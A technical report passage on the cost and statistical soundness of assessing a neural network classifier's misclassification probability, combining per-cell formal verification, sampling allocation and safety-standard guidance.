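α,β-CROWN also takes about 6 seconds to start up, which adds up to about 12 days if the assessor launches it separately for each of 170,000 cells. A practical assessment therefore has to load the network once and then process many cells. The competition does not yet test this, but its organisers list a batch-processing mode as an idea for future years.

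#### Timeouts

Cells that a method cannot resolve within the time limit can take up most of the total running time. Wang and Tsiotras gave each method 120 seconds per problem. On an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, splitting on inputs resolved 10 of 30 problems and took 80.02 seconds on average. The 20 timeouts contribute 80 seconds to that average, so the ten resolved problems took about 0.6 seconds in total. A one-second limit would have produced the same results in less than a hundredth of the time.

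Other verifiers need more time. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level (2025)* examines tools that analyse the program code of a network, with a time limit of 900 seconds. Their correct verdicts were spread fairly evenly over that time, so a shorter limit would have lost many of them. Almost all the incorrect verdicts came within the first few seconds, so quick answers from such tools call for caution.

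*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability (2026)* reports timeout rates for α,β-CROWN under a limit of 45 seconds of branch and bound per query. In the main experiments, 1 per cent of queries timed out on MNIST and CIFAR-10, 1.6 per cent on traffic signs and 5 per cent on TaxiNet, a network for steering aircraft on the ground. If 1 per cent of 170,000 cells timed out, those cells would take 21 hours, about as long as the whole published MNIST assessment. At 5 per cent, they would take more than four days. The rate depends on the property being verified as well as the network. In experiments that varied the property's tolerance, the MNIST rate averaged 3.6 per cent.

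An assessor can estimate the computing time by running the verifier on a few hundred randomly chosen cells and recording how long it takes to decide each one. The average time is unreliable if only a few of these cells time out. The share of cells still undecided after 1, 10 and 100 seconds is more useful for choosing a time limit.

Cells with errors rarely take long to assess, because a search often finds a counterexample quickly. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) focus on cells that have no errors but are hard to verify. They build networks for which they can derive the right answer by hand, then make the proof gradually harder. In one construction, the neurons come in pairs, and each neuron can switch on or off within the cell, but at least one in each pair is always on. Most verifiers first treat the neurons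 separately and miss this connection, as interval arithmetic did in the example cell. Another construction places the edge of the cell just short of the nearest error. Cells of the same size in the same network can therefore take very different amounts of time to assess.

### Reusing work between cells

The simplest way to save work is to verify several neighbouring cells as one block. If a verifier proves that the network returns "red" throughout a block, each cell in it has λ_i = 0 if its correct label is "red" and λ_i = 1 if its correct label is "green". If the proof fails, the assessor divides the block into quarters and tries again.

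Suppose a unit square contains 256 × 256 = 65,536 cells, the classifier's boundary between red and green is a single vertical line, and the verifier settles every block that the line does not cross. Starting from the whole square, the verifier needs 1,021 queries and leaves 256 cells along the line unsettled. These figures are inferred from the geometry, since Zhao and colleagues did not use a verifier. As with subdividing a single cell, the saving shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. The highest-ranked cells in a compressed image space also may not form convenient blocks.

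Cells can also share parts of a proof. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method based on templates. A template is a set of ranges for the neurons at one layer, wide enough to cover many regions but narrow enough for the verifier to prove that the remaining layers return the correct label. For a new region, the verifier computes ranges only as far as that layer. If these ranges all lie within the template, the proof is complete.

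This can work even when neither region contains the other. Fischer and colleagues compared changing every pixel of an MNIST image by up to 0.1 with changing a patch of 2 × 2 pixels arbitrarily. The ranges computed for the patch change lay within those for the whole-image change in 61 per cent of cases after the first layer and 83 per cent after the fifth. They suggest that the share rises because the computed ranges become less precise from layer to layer and because similar images produce increasingly similar values as they pass through the network.

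Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, give a formula for the gain. Let L be the number of layers, k the layer with the template and ρ the share of regions that match it. Let c be the extra cost of building and checking templates, as a fraction of the ordinary proof time. If every layer takes equally long, the speed-up is

1 / (1 + c − ρ(L − k)/L)

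With seven layers, c = 0.05 and ρ = 0.8, proofs run about 2.1 times as fast as ordinary verification if the template is after the second layer, but only 1.2 times as fast if it is after the fifth. If 5 per cent of regions match the template after the second layer, the method is slightly slower than ordinary verification.

Match rates vary widely between networks and training methods. A template has to allow for every neuron whose sign varies in any region it covers. If different regions involve different neurons, the template becomes too loose to prove anything. Das and colleagues therefore built FastCert, which runs a small sample of queries first to determine where to put templates, or whether to use them at all. On regions where a few pixels can change arbitrarily, it was on average 1.13 times as fast as the earlier template method.

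These experiments mostly concern many regions around one image. Fischer and colleagues also observed sharing between different images, which is closer to sharing between neighbouring cells, but its value for a full partition can still only be inferred. Templates also speed up only the fast, incomplete bounds. If those take 0.02 seconds per cell, doubling their speed saves 28 minutes over 170,000 cells and does not help with the cells that time out.

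### How the costs grow

In the last column of the table, the totals for the two sampling methods assume a million forward passes a second, which is plausible for a small network on a graphics card. The other totals use published times or limits from different machines, so only large differences between rows are meaningful.

| Method | More input dimensions | Larger network | Rarer errors | Example: 170,000 cells |
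|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap bounds | Little extra time, but often fewer proofs | Moderate extra time and fewer proofs | No change | 1 to 2.4 hours at 0.02 to 0.05 s |
| Complete verification | Exponential if it splits inputs | Exponential in the worst case | No change if the search finds an error, otherwise often slow | Up to 197 days at 100 s |
| Probabilistic branch and bound on neurons | Mainly affects the probability calculations | Exponential in the worst case | Needs narrower bounds and more exact probabilities | 12 hours to 128 days at 0.25 to 65 s |
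| Simple sampling | Only the time per forward pass | Only the time per forward pass | Proportional to 1/λ_i | 6 days for 3 million inputs per cell |
| Multilevel splitting | More moves per level | Only the time per forward pass | Roughly proportional to log(1/λ_i) | 98 days for 50 million passes per cell |
| CLEVER | Only the time per gradient | Only the time per gradient | No change, but it does not estimate λ_i | 41 days at 20.6 s |

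In the sampling rows, simple sampling gives an upper limit of one in a million on λ_i, whereas splitting estimates a probability that small. Simple sampling would need about a year to match that precision in every cell.

The figures for quickly computed bounds and probabilistic branch and bound come from Wang and Tsiotras's MNIST experiments. The experiments compared the correct class with only one competitor, so with ten classes, assessing a cell could take up to nine times as long. Between the smallest and largest fully connected networks, the time for the quickly computed bounds rose only from 0.02 to 0.05 seconds, but the share of problems they settled fell from 70 to 7 per cent.

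Branch and bound also usually takes longer on larger networks. On convolutional CIFAR-10 networks with 32 channels, the better version of BaB-prob took an average of 5.6 seconds with two hidden layers and 84.5 seconds with four. Its success rate fell from 97 to 33 per cent.

The work grows in proportion to the number of cells for all six methods, unless proofs cover whole blocks of cells. For sampling, it grows because the assessor requires a separate limit for every cell. Supporting λ_i ≤ 0.01 in each of the 62,500 cells of the running example takes 299 correct inputs per cell, or about 19 million in total. If the assessor only needs λ ≤ 0.01 for the classifier as a whole, 299 correct inputs drawn from the operational profile are enough at the same confidence.

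### A staged procedure

Since most cells are easy and a few are very expensive, it makes sense to start with the cheapest methods:

1. Search every cell for a counterexample. If the search finds one, the cell goes straight to sampling.
2. Compute cheap bounds for the remaining cells, and set aside every cell that they prove free of errors.
3. Send selected open cells to a complete verifier with a short time limit.
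4. Sample all cells that are still without a proof.

Step 3 should favour cells with a large operational mass, because uncertainty about λ_i matters most there. Among cells of similar mass, those whose quickly computed bound only just failed are the most promising. Troxell and colleagues propose a "Difficulty Profile", a set of measurable quantities that describe why an instance is hard. An assessor might use it to predict which cells will time out.

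The random sample in step 4 must be independent of the search in step 1. Adding the counterexample to the count would make errors look more common than they are, because it was found by a deliberate search for errors.

Suppose the first two steps together take 0.1 seconds for each of the 170,000 cells, find errors in 10 per cent of them and prove 60 per cent safe. The assessor sends 8,500 of the 51,000 open cells to a complete verifier for at most 10 seconds each, then samples every cell not proved safe at 0.43 seconds per cell. The first two steps take 4.7 hours, the verifier at most 23.6 hours and the sampling at most 8.1 hours, for a total of at most about a day and a half. The shares are invented, and step 4 would take far longer for a network on which quickly computed bounds rarely succeed.

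Verifiers already work in stages within a single query. According to Kaulen and colleagues, NNV first tries a fixed number of sampled inputs, then a loose approximation, then a tighter one, and finally an exact analysis if time allows. FastCert's trial on a few queries similarly saves computation. This report infers from these methods that one could choose cells for verification by operational mass and use sampling for the rest. Zhao and colleagues used only one estimator for each dataset.

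### Dividing the samples between cells

Step 4 leaves the question of how many inputs to draw from each cell. Suppose the assessor knows the operational masses and draws n_i inputs from cell i. The variance of the estimate of λ is then

Σ Op_i² λ_i(1 − λ_i)/n_i

One more input in cell i lowers this sum by about Op_i² λ_i(1 − λ_i)/n_i². If the reduction were larger in one cell than in another, moving an input to that cell would improve the estimate. The best division therefore makes the reductions equal, which means choosing

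n_i in proportion to Op_i √(λ_i(1 − λ_i))

Statisticians call this Neyman allocation. It gives more samples to cells that receive many inputs in use and cells where the outcome is hard to predict, and none to proved cells.

Cells A and B are two versions of the example cell. Cell A has an operational mass of 0.2 and δ = 0.1, so λ_A = 0.01. Cell B has a mass of 0.8 and δ = 0.01, so λ_B = 0.0001. The true λ is 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.0001 = 0.00208. The results below are for 10,000 inputs divided between the two cells.

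| Division | Inputs in A | Inputs in B | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neyman allocation | 7,133 | 2,867 | 0.00028 |
| Equal | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.00030 |
| By operational mass | 2,000 | 8,000 | 0.00045 |

Dividing the inputs among cells by operational mass alone would take about 26,500 inputs to match the precision of the best division. Giving each cell the same number of inputs is nearly as precise as the best division here, but with thousands of cells it would waste most of the inputs on cells that hardly matter.

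#### When the pilot sample contains no errors

The rule requires λ_i, the value the assessor wants to estimate. The usual solution is to draw a small pilot sample from each cell and use k/n in place of λ_i. If the pilot finds no errors in a cell, k/n is zero and the rule allocates no further inputs to that cell.

A pilot of 100 inputs per cell finds no errors in cell B 99 per cent of the time. In the most common outcome, it finds errors only in A, and all the remaining inputs go to A. This has little effect on the estimate of λ, because B contributes only 0.00008. But 100 correct inputs only show that λ_B ≤ 0.030 at 95 per cent confidence. Since B has a mass of 0.8, its contribution could be as high as 0.024, more than eleven times the true λ. In another 36 per cent of pilots, neither cell shows an error, so both weights are zero and the rule can't allocate the remaining inputs.

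A simple remedy is to use (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is never zero. If the pilot finds one error in A and none in B, the rule then assigns 26 per cent of the remaining inputs to A and 74 per cent to B. The assessor can draw these inputs in batches and recalculate after each one. As correct inputs accumulate in B, its share falls. This formula is only for dividing the inputs between cells, and the final estimate should still use the actual counts.

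A cell with a large mass and no pilot errors is also a good candidate for the complete verifier in step 3, so the assessor may want to run the pilot before choosing which cells to verify.

Uneven sampling has precedents in neural network testing. Dong and colleagues cite two studies that choose test inputs selectively to estimate a network's accuracy in operation with less effort. Neither uses evidence about robustness within cells, so it remains to be tested how well a pilot sample would guide the division of samples among thousands of small cells.

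## What proofs and estimates each support in a reliability claim

The assessor now has verdicts for some cells, bounds for others and rough estimates for the rest. These add up to a figure for λ, but how firmly the assessor can state it depends on what each kind of result supports.

### The claim each result supports

The table gives one sentence for each kind of result, worded as strongly as the evidence allows. The figures come from the earlier calculations for the example cell.

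| Result | What the assessor may write | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Proof (safe variant) | "The classifier labels every input in this cell correctly, so λ_i = 0." | Correct label; a sound verifier that models the deployed program |
| Counterexample (δ = 0.001) | "The classifier mislabels the input (1, 0)." | Correct label |
| Proved range (δ = 0.1, 20 × 20 grid) | "If inputs are uniformly distributed in this cell, λ_i is between 0.005 and 0.015." | Correct label; sound verifier; distribution within the cell |
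| Exact confidence bound (1,000 correct inputs) | "A procedure that is wrong in at most 5 per cent of repetitions gives λ_i ≤ 0.003 for uniformly distributed inputs." | Correct label; distribution within the cell; independent draws |
| Splitting estimate (δ = 0.001) | "Multilevel splitting estimates λ_i at about one in a million for uniformly distributed inputs. This is not an upper limit." | Correct label; distribution within the cell; enough moves, and no error region out of their reach |
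| Extreme-value estimate (δ = 0.001) | "If the fitted tail continues down to a margin of zero, λ_i is about one in a million for uniformly distributed inputs." | Correct label; distribution within the cell; the tail model and its fitted shape |

All six sentences depend on the label. If it is wrong, a proved cell has λ_i = 1 instead of 0.

The conformal mode of the verifier NNV supports the same kind of claim as the exact confidence bound. In an example from the NNV3 documentation page *Probabilistic Verification Theory*, the program sorts 100,000 sampled scores and takes the second largest as its limit. The probability that a new random input stays within this limit is then above 99.99 per cent, with more than 99.95 per cent confidence. If every output within the limit has a positive margin, the assessor may claim λ_i ≤ 0.0001 at that confidence. A random sample of 100,000 inputs with one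 error supports the same claim, because both calculations use the same binomial formula.

If a splitting run on a cell finds no misclassified input, the assessor can report only this result and that the estimate fell below the chosen cut-off. Webb and colleagues call such a cell "probably-unsatisfiable", but their algorithm does not give the probability that this conclusion is wrong.

### Random inputs and chosen inputs

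Only the proof gives a figure for λ_i that holds for every distribution within the cell, and therefore also against an attacker who picks the worst point. The other figures apply to inputs that arise by chance.

The proved range for the misclassification probability does not limit how often an attacker can succeed. It weights each small box by the probability that an input falls there, but an attacker can ignore those weights. If even one box consists entirely of errors, the attacker can succeed every time by choosing inputs from it.

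Some statistical guarantees cover inputs chosen by an attacker. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an input and returns the label that the network gives most often. According to the NNV3 documentation, the smoothing guarantee covers the worst input in a region, but it applies to the noisy classifier and not to the original network. The conformal guarantee applies to the original network but only to random inputs. An assessor who reports a statistical guarantee should therefore state whether the inputs were random or only the noise that the method added.

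### Combining proofs, samples and gaps

Suppose that 10,000 cells each have an operational mass of 0.0001. They fall into three groups:

- A verifier has proved 7,000 cells free of errors. Their total mass is 0.70.
- The assessor has drawn 10,000 random inputs from each of 2,800 cells, and the classifier labelled all of them correctly. These cells have a mass of 0.28.
- The remaining 200 cells, with a mass of 0.02, have no result, so the assessor must allow for λ_i = 1.

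If b is an upper limit on the average λ_i of the sampled cells, then

λ ≤ 0.70 × 0 + 0.28 × b + 0.02 × 1

The assessor can find b in two ways, by limiting each cell separately or by pooling the samples.

#### A separate limit for every cell

If 10,000 inputs sampled from a single cell are all classified correctly, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on that cell's misclassification probability is 0.0003. The assessor can't assume that this limit holds for all 2,800 cells at once, because each cell's limit has up to a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, and the chance that at least one is wrong could be close to 1.

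To make all the limits hold together with 95 per cent confidence, the assessor can divide the permitted 5 per cent equally among the cells. Each limit then has a chance of at most 0.05/2,800, or about 0.000018, of being wrong. The chance that any of them is wrong is at most the sum of these chances, which is 5 per cent. The argument does not require the cells to be independent of one another. The limit for each cell becomes

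1 − (0.05/2,800)^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.00109

The sampled cells then contribute at most 0.28 × 0.00109 ≈ 0.0003, and the total is λ ≤ 0.0203.

This is very cautious about the sampled part because it allows for every cell being at its limit at once. If they all were, the 28 million inputs would have produced about 30,600 errors, but they produced none.

#### One limit for the pooled sample

Pooling treats the 28 million inputs as one sample. Let a be the true average of λ_i over the 2,800 cells. The probability that the whole sample contains no errors is the product of (1 − λ_i)^10,000 over all the cells. For a given average, this product is largest when all the λ_i are equal, since a geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean. The probability of seeing no errors is therefore at most (1 − a)^28,000,000. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

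a ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/28,000,000) ≈ 0.000000107

The sampled cells now contribute at most 0.00000003, and the total is λ ≤ 0.02000003.

Pooling is valid here even if the cells' error rates differ widely, because every sampled cell has the same operational mass and the same number of samples. The average error rate across the samples therefore gives each cell the same weight as it has in use. Suppose instead that one cell held 0.14 of the operational mass, half of the sampled total, but still received only 10,000 of the 28 million inputs. With a λ_i of 0.0003, it would still show no errors about 5 per cent of the time. Its contribution to λ would be 0.000042, about 1,400 times the pooled limit.

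When samples are not in proportion to mass, as after Neyman allocation, the assessor can correct the pooled limit. The assessor divides each cell's share of the sampled mass by that cell's share of the samples, then multiplies the limit by the largest ratio. If no ratio exceeds 2, the corrected limit is at most twice the original.

#### The unassessed mass

The two methods give limits for the sampled cells that differ by a factor of about 10,000, but the totals are 0.0203 and 0.0200. The 200 cells without a result account for almost all of both totals. Drawing ten times as many inputs from the sampled cells would lower the pooled total by less than 0.00000003. Drawing 10,000 inputs from each of the 200 remaining cells would increase the number of samples by only 7 per cent. If those samples also contained no errors, the pooled total would fall from 0.02 to 0.00000003.

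Sampling cannot improve the estimated misclassification probability of a cell with conflicting labels, because there is no single correct label to compare predictions with. The assessor would have to divide such cells further or collect more data.

If labelled inputs from actual use are available, 147 of them, all classified correctly, are enough to support λ ≤ 0.0203 with the same confidence, without any cells. The advantage of sampling within cells is that each random input takes its label from its cell, so nobody has to label 28 million images. This helps little if 2 per cent of the operational mass remains unassessed.

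### Uses of results for single cells

An assessor who only needs the overall rate does not need precise results for individual cells. If the sampled cells may contribute up to 0.001 to λ, their average λ_i has to be below about 0.0036. To test this, the assessor picks one of the 2,800 cells at random for each input, then a random point inside it. If all of 838 such inputs are classified correctly, they support the bound with 95 per cent confidence. The 28 million inputs in the example made the results for individual cells more precise, but this extra precision does not show in the total.

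Results for single cells can show where the classifier is weak. If the 28 million inputs had contained 30 errors, the pooled rate would have been about one in a million. But if all 30 had come from the same cell, that cell's estimated λ_i would have been 0.003, and the developer would have known where to collect more training data.

Limits for individual cells remain useful if the operational profile changes. The pooled limit of 0.000000107 applies only while the sampled cells keep their relative masses. If one sampled cell began to receive half of all inputs, the assessor would need a limit for that cell.

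The pooled sample can provide a limit for each cell. Since no λ_i is negative, none can exceed their sum, which is at most 2,800 × 0.000000107 ≈ 0.0003. The cell that receives half of all inputs would therefore contribute at most 0.00015. The limit of 0.0003 holds for all 2,800 cells at once and is tighter than the separate limit of 0.00109. But errors anywhere in the 28 million inputs raise it, and with six or more, the separate limits are tighter for the cells without errors. The assessor should choose between the methods before drawing the sample.

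#### Checking the masses

The same limit helps when the operational masses are uncertain. Suppose 200 of 10,000 independent recorded inputs fall in the unassessed cells. With 97.5 per cent confidence, the mass of those cells is at most 0.0229. At the same confidence, no sampled cell has a λ_i above 0.00037. Both limits hold together with 95 per cent confidence, so λ is at most 0.0229 + 0.00037 ≈ 0.0233, whatever the masses of the individual sampled cells. Counting the inputs in the unassessed cells requires no labels, but the recorded inputs must resemble those in future use.

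Aviation guidance also requires developers to re-examine their evidence when the use changes. *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), considers a model approved for one airport that an operator wants to use at another. The developer has to collect and label data for the new conditions, and 12 of the 15 objectives for the learning process apply again. If only the hardware changes, the learning objectives stay satisfied, but all 11 implementation objectives apply again. A proof that λ_i = 0 still holds at another airport as long as the cell and its label stay the same, but it may not hold on different hardware, which can change the rounding.

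### When proofs are worth their cost

In the worked example, proofs seem almost unnecessary. If the assessor had instead sampled the 7,000 proved cells at the same rate, the pooled limit on the contribution of all 9,800 assessed cells would still be 0.00000003. The proofs avoided 70 million forward passes, which take just over a minute at a million passes a second. The case for proofs depends on situations where inputs are adversarial or the target is extremely low.

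If an attacker can alter each input but cannot move it out of its cell, the classifier labels at least 70 per cent of inputs correctly, because they fall in proved cells. It might mislabel all the others, since no number of correctly labelled samples rules out an error somewhere in a cell. The limit on λ therefore rises from 0.02 for random inputs to 0.30 under attack. If the attacker can also choose the cell, one error in any cell they can reach is enough for the attack to succeed, so the assessor would have to prove all of those cells.

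Classifiers may need very low error probabilities because they run so often. A camera system that classifies 30 images a second processes nearly a billion images in a year of continuous use, so an error probability of one in a billion means about one error a year. Pooled sampling can support that figure with 3 billion correctly classified inputs, which would take 50 minutes at a million passes a second. Supporting it separately in each of 170,000 cells would take about 16 years, even without a statistical correction for the number of cells.

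The assumptions also have to hold much more precisely at such low probabilities. If the true density in parts of the sampled cells is up to 100 times the uniform density, a limit of one in a billion rises to one in 10 million. Proofs avoid this problem, but they don't help with wrong labels or unassessed cells. To meet a target of one in a billion, at most a billionth of the operational mass can go unassessed.

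A proof may be wrong because the verifier has a bug. An assessor who puts the chance of a serious bug at one in a thousand cannot be more than 99.9 per cent sure of a claim that rests on the proofs alone. Sampling the proved cells as well takes little computation and guards against this problem. If the extra 70 million inputs contain no errors, the limit of 0.00000003 for random inputs holds at 95 per cent confidence even if every proof is wrong. If they do contain an error, the assessor has found a bug or a mismatch between the verifier's model and the deployed program.

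### Safety arguments

A safety case has to connect these results to a target for the whole system. Dong and colleagues derive the classifier's target with a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to combinations of component failures and their probabilities. The system's target comes from regulation or from a comparison with existing systems. French railway law, for example, requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones, and self-driving cars are often compared with average human drivers. An upper limit on λ can be used directly in the fault tree, but a splitting or extreme-value estimate needs a separate argument that it is not too low.

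#### Proofs as a starting belief

Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, combine proofs with experience from operation. First, a verifier proves that regions around known inputs contain no change of label. If these regions cover all but a share ε of the operational mass, the error probability is at most ε. The assessor may still doubt whether the verifier is correct and whether all inputs in a region share the same correct label. With a degree of doubt 1 − θ, the proofs support the statement

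P(λ ≤ ε) = θ

Here P expresses the assessor's belief, whereas a confidence level describes how often a sampling procedure succeeds.

The second step updates this belief as the system operates without failures. Ordinary Bayesian analysis requires a complete prior distribution, which describes how plausible the assessor finds each value of λ before seeing the operating data. The proofs supply only one point of that distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference therefore uses the least favourable result among all priors that agree with this point.

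For a required limit p above ε, the least favourable prior can be worked out by hand. It places the belief θ exactly at ε, the highest value that the proofs allow, and the remaining belief just above p. After n independent inputs without a failure, the belief that λ ≤ p is then at least

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

With ε = 0.0001, θ = 0.9 and p = 0.001, 830 correct inputs raise this belief from 90 to 95 per cent. The exact rule for random samples requires 2,995 correct inputs for 95 per cent confidence in the same limit. With the proofs, the assessor needs about two thousand fewer inputs, but this reduction depends entirely on the assessor's initial 90 per cent belief.

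If the required limit is ε itself, failure-free operation adds no support for the claim, because the least favourable prior then places all the belief at ε or just above it, and the operating record is almost equally likely under either value. The proofs give no support to a requirement below ε. In the worked example, they leave 0.30 of the mass uncovered, so ε is 0.30 and they do not support a requirement of 0.001.

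Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that choosing θ rigorously is an open problem and that it may require expert judgement and statistics on how often verification tools fail. They also assume that inputs are independent and that the operational profile stays constant, though they describe changes in the profile as a major challenge for any argument based on experience in use.

#### How strong a guarantee can be

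The 2020 paper treats a safety-critical network much like conventional software, for which developers collect evidence that the program may have no faults. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), a group that includes two of the same researchers, are less hopeful. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, they consider it unlikely that a perfect network exists for any real application, because failures are too easy to find.

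They distinguish three strengths of guarantee. A deterministic guarantee rules out failures, and a probabilistic one rules them out with a certain probability. A statistical guarantee, the weakest, states with a given confidence that the error probability is below a small limit. They recommend the statistical guarantee because they regard a deterministic one as infeasible in practice, given the uncertain environment, and see no practical way to obtain a tight probabilistic one.

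The objection to deterministic guarantees is convincing for a whole system but does not apply to a single cell. A proof that λ_i = 0 does not establish how often inputs fall in the cell or what happens outside it. Uncertainty about the environment enters through the operational masses, where the assessor can treat it statistically.

Bensalem and colleagues propose running the network alongside a monitor, which draws boxes around groups of past correct and incorrect decisions. The monitor accepts a new decision if it falls in a box of correct ones and rejects it if it falls in a box of incorrect ones. One statistical bound covers the error probability within each box, and another covers how likely a future input is to fall in any of the boxes. They leave combining the two bounds for future work, but the sum in the worked example is one possible way to do it.

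A monitor could also pass every input from the 200 unassessed cells to a human operator. This would lower the pooled limit on the classifier's undetected errors from 0.02 to 0.00000003, but an operator would have to handle 2 per cent of all inputs.

### Standards and official guidance

ISO/IEC 24029, the international standard for assessing the robustness of neural networks, covers the two kinds of evidence in separate parts. In part 2, on formal methods, ISO (2023) states that statistical analysis can demonstrate that a system maintains its performance under varying conditions, but that proving it requires some form of formal analysis. ISO also warns that a guarantee for the region around one test input does not extend to other inputs. The reliability model therefore needs a result for every cell.

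Part 3, on statistical methods, is a December 2025 draft that ISO lists as under development, with voting closed. In it, ISO (2025) describes methods such as multilevel splitting as "not sound" but able to explore the entire input space and provide counterexamples. The second half of this description overstates what the methods can do, since any finite sample leaves almost all of the space untested, and splitting can miss an isolated error region.

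The draft requires the assessor to set the critical failure probability before the assessment, so that the assessor can't choose a target that the results happen to meet. With a target of 0.01, the worked example would fail, and the assessor would have to examine more cells instead of raising the target to 0.02. The draft also recommends using extreme-value methods like CLEVER only to compare models, not to assess one model in absolute terms. This matches the evidence on their accuracy, although a comparison can also mislead if one of the networks masks its gradients.

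For deployment, the draft recommends using statistical tests to check whether a change in numerical precision or software has affected the network's robustness. These tests complement proofs well because they run the deployed program.

#### Cars, industrial plants and aircraft

In their 2025 review, *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, Fink, Adiego and colleagues report that ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles, ISO/IEC 24029 and the technical report ISO/IEC 5469 recommend formal methods for high-risk systems. IEC 61511, the functional safety standard for the process industry, does not yet cover neural networks in safety systems. Fink and colleagues add that safety engineers, control engineers and formal methods specialists often describe requirements in different terms. The specialists may therefore need several attempts to turn a safety requirement into a property that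 a verifier can check.

In aviation, EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* presents joint work with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace on using formal methods in learning assurance, the part of the agency's framework that covers how developers build and check a trained model. On its page for a later research project, EASA describes formal methods as an efficient way to meet certification objectives. That project's final report also covers statistical questions. EASA lists the report's main subjects as the representativeness of data, guarantees of generalisation to new inputs, and robustness. In the reliability model, representativeness concerns the operational masses, and robustness concerns the behaviour within cells.

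The aviation rules for AI are not yet final. EASA's proposal NPA 2025-07 set out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this framework to the rules for individual areas of aviation. An industry standard for certifying machine learning on aircraft, ED-324/ARP6983, was also still in development when Kirov described it in the notice for a 2026 conference talk, *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*.
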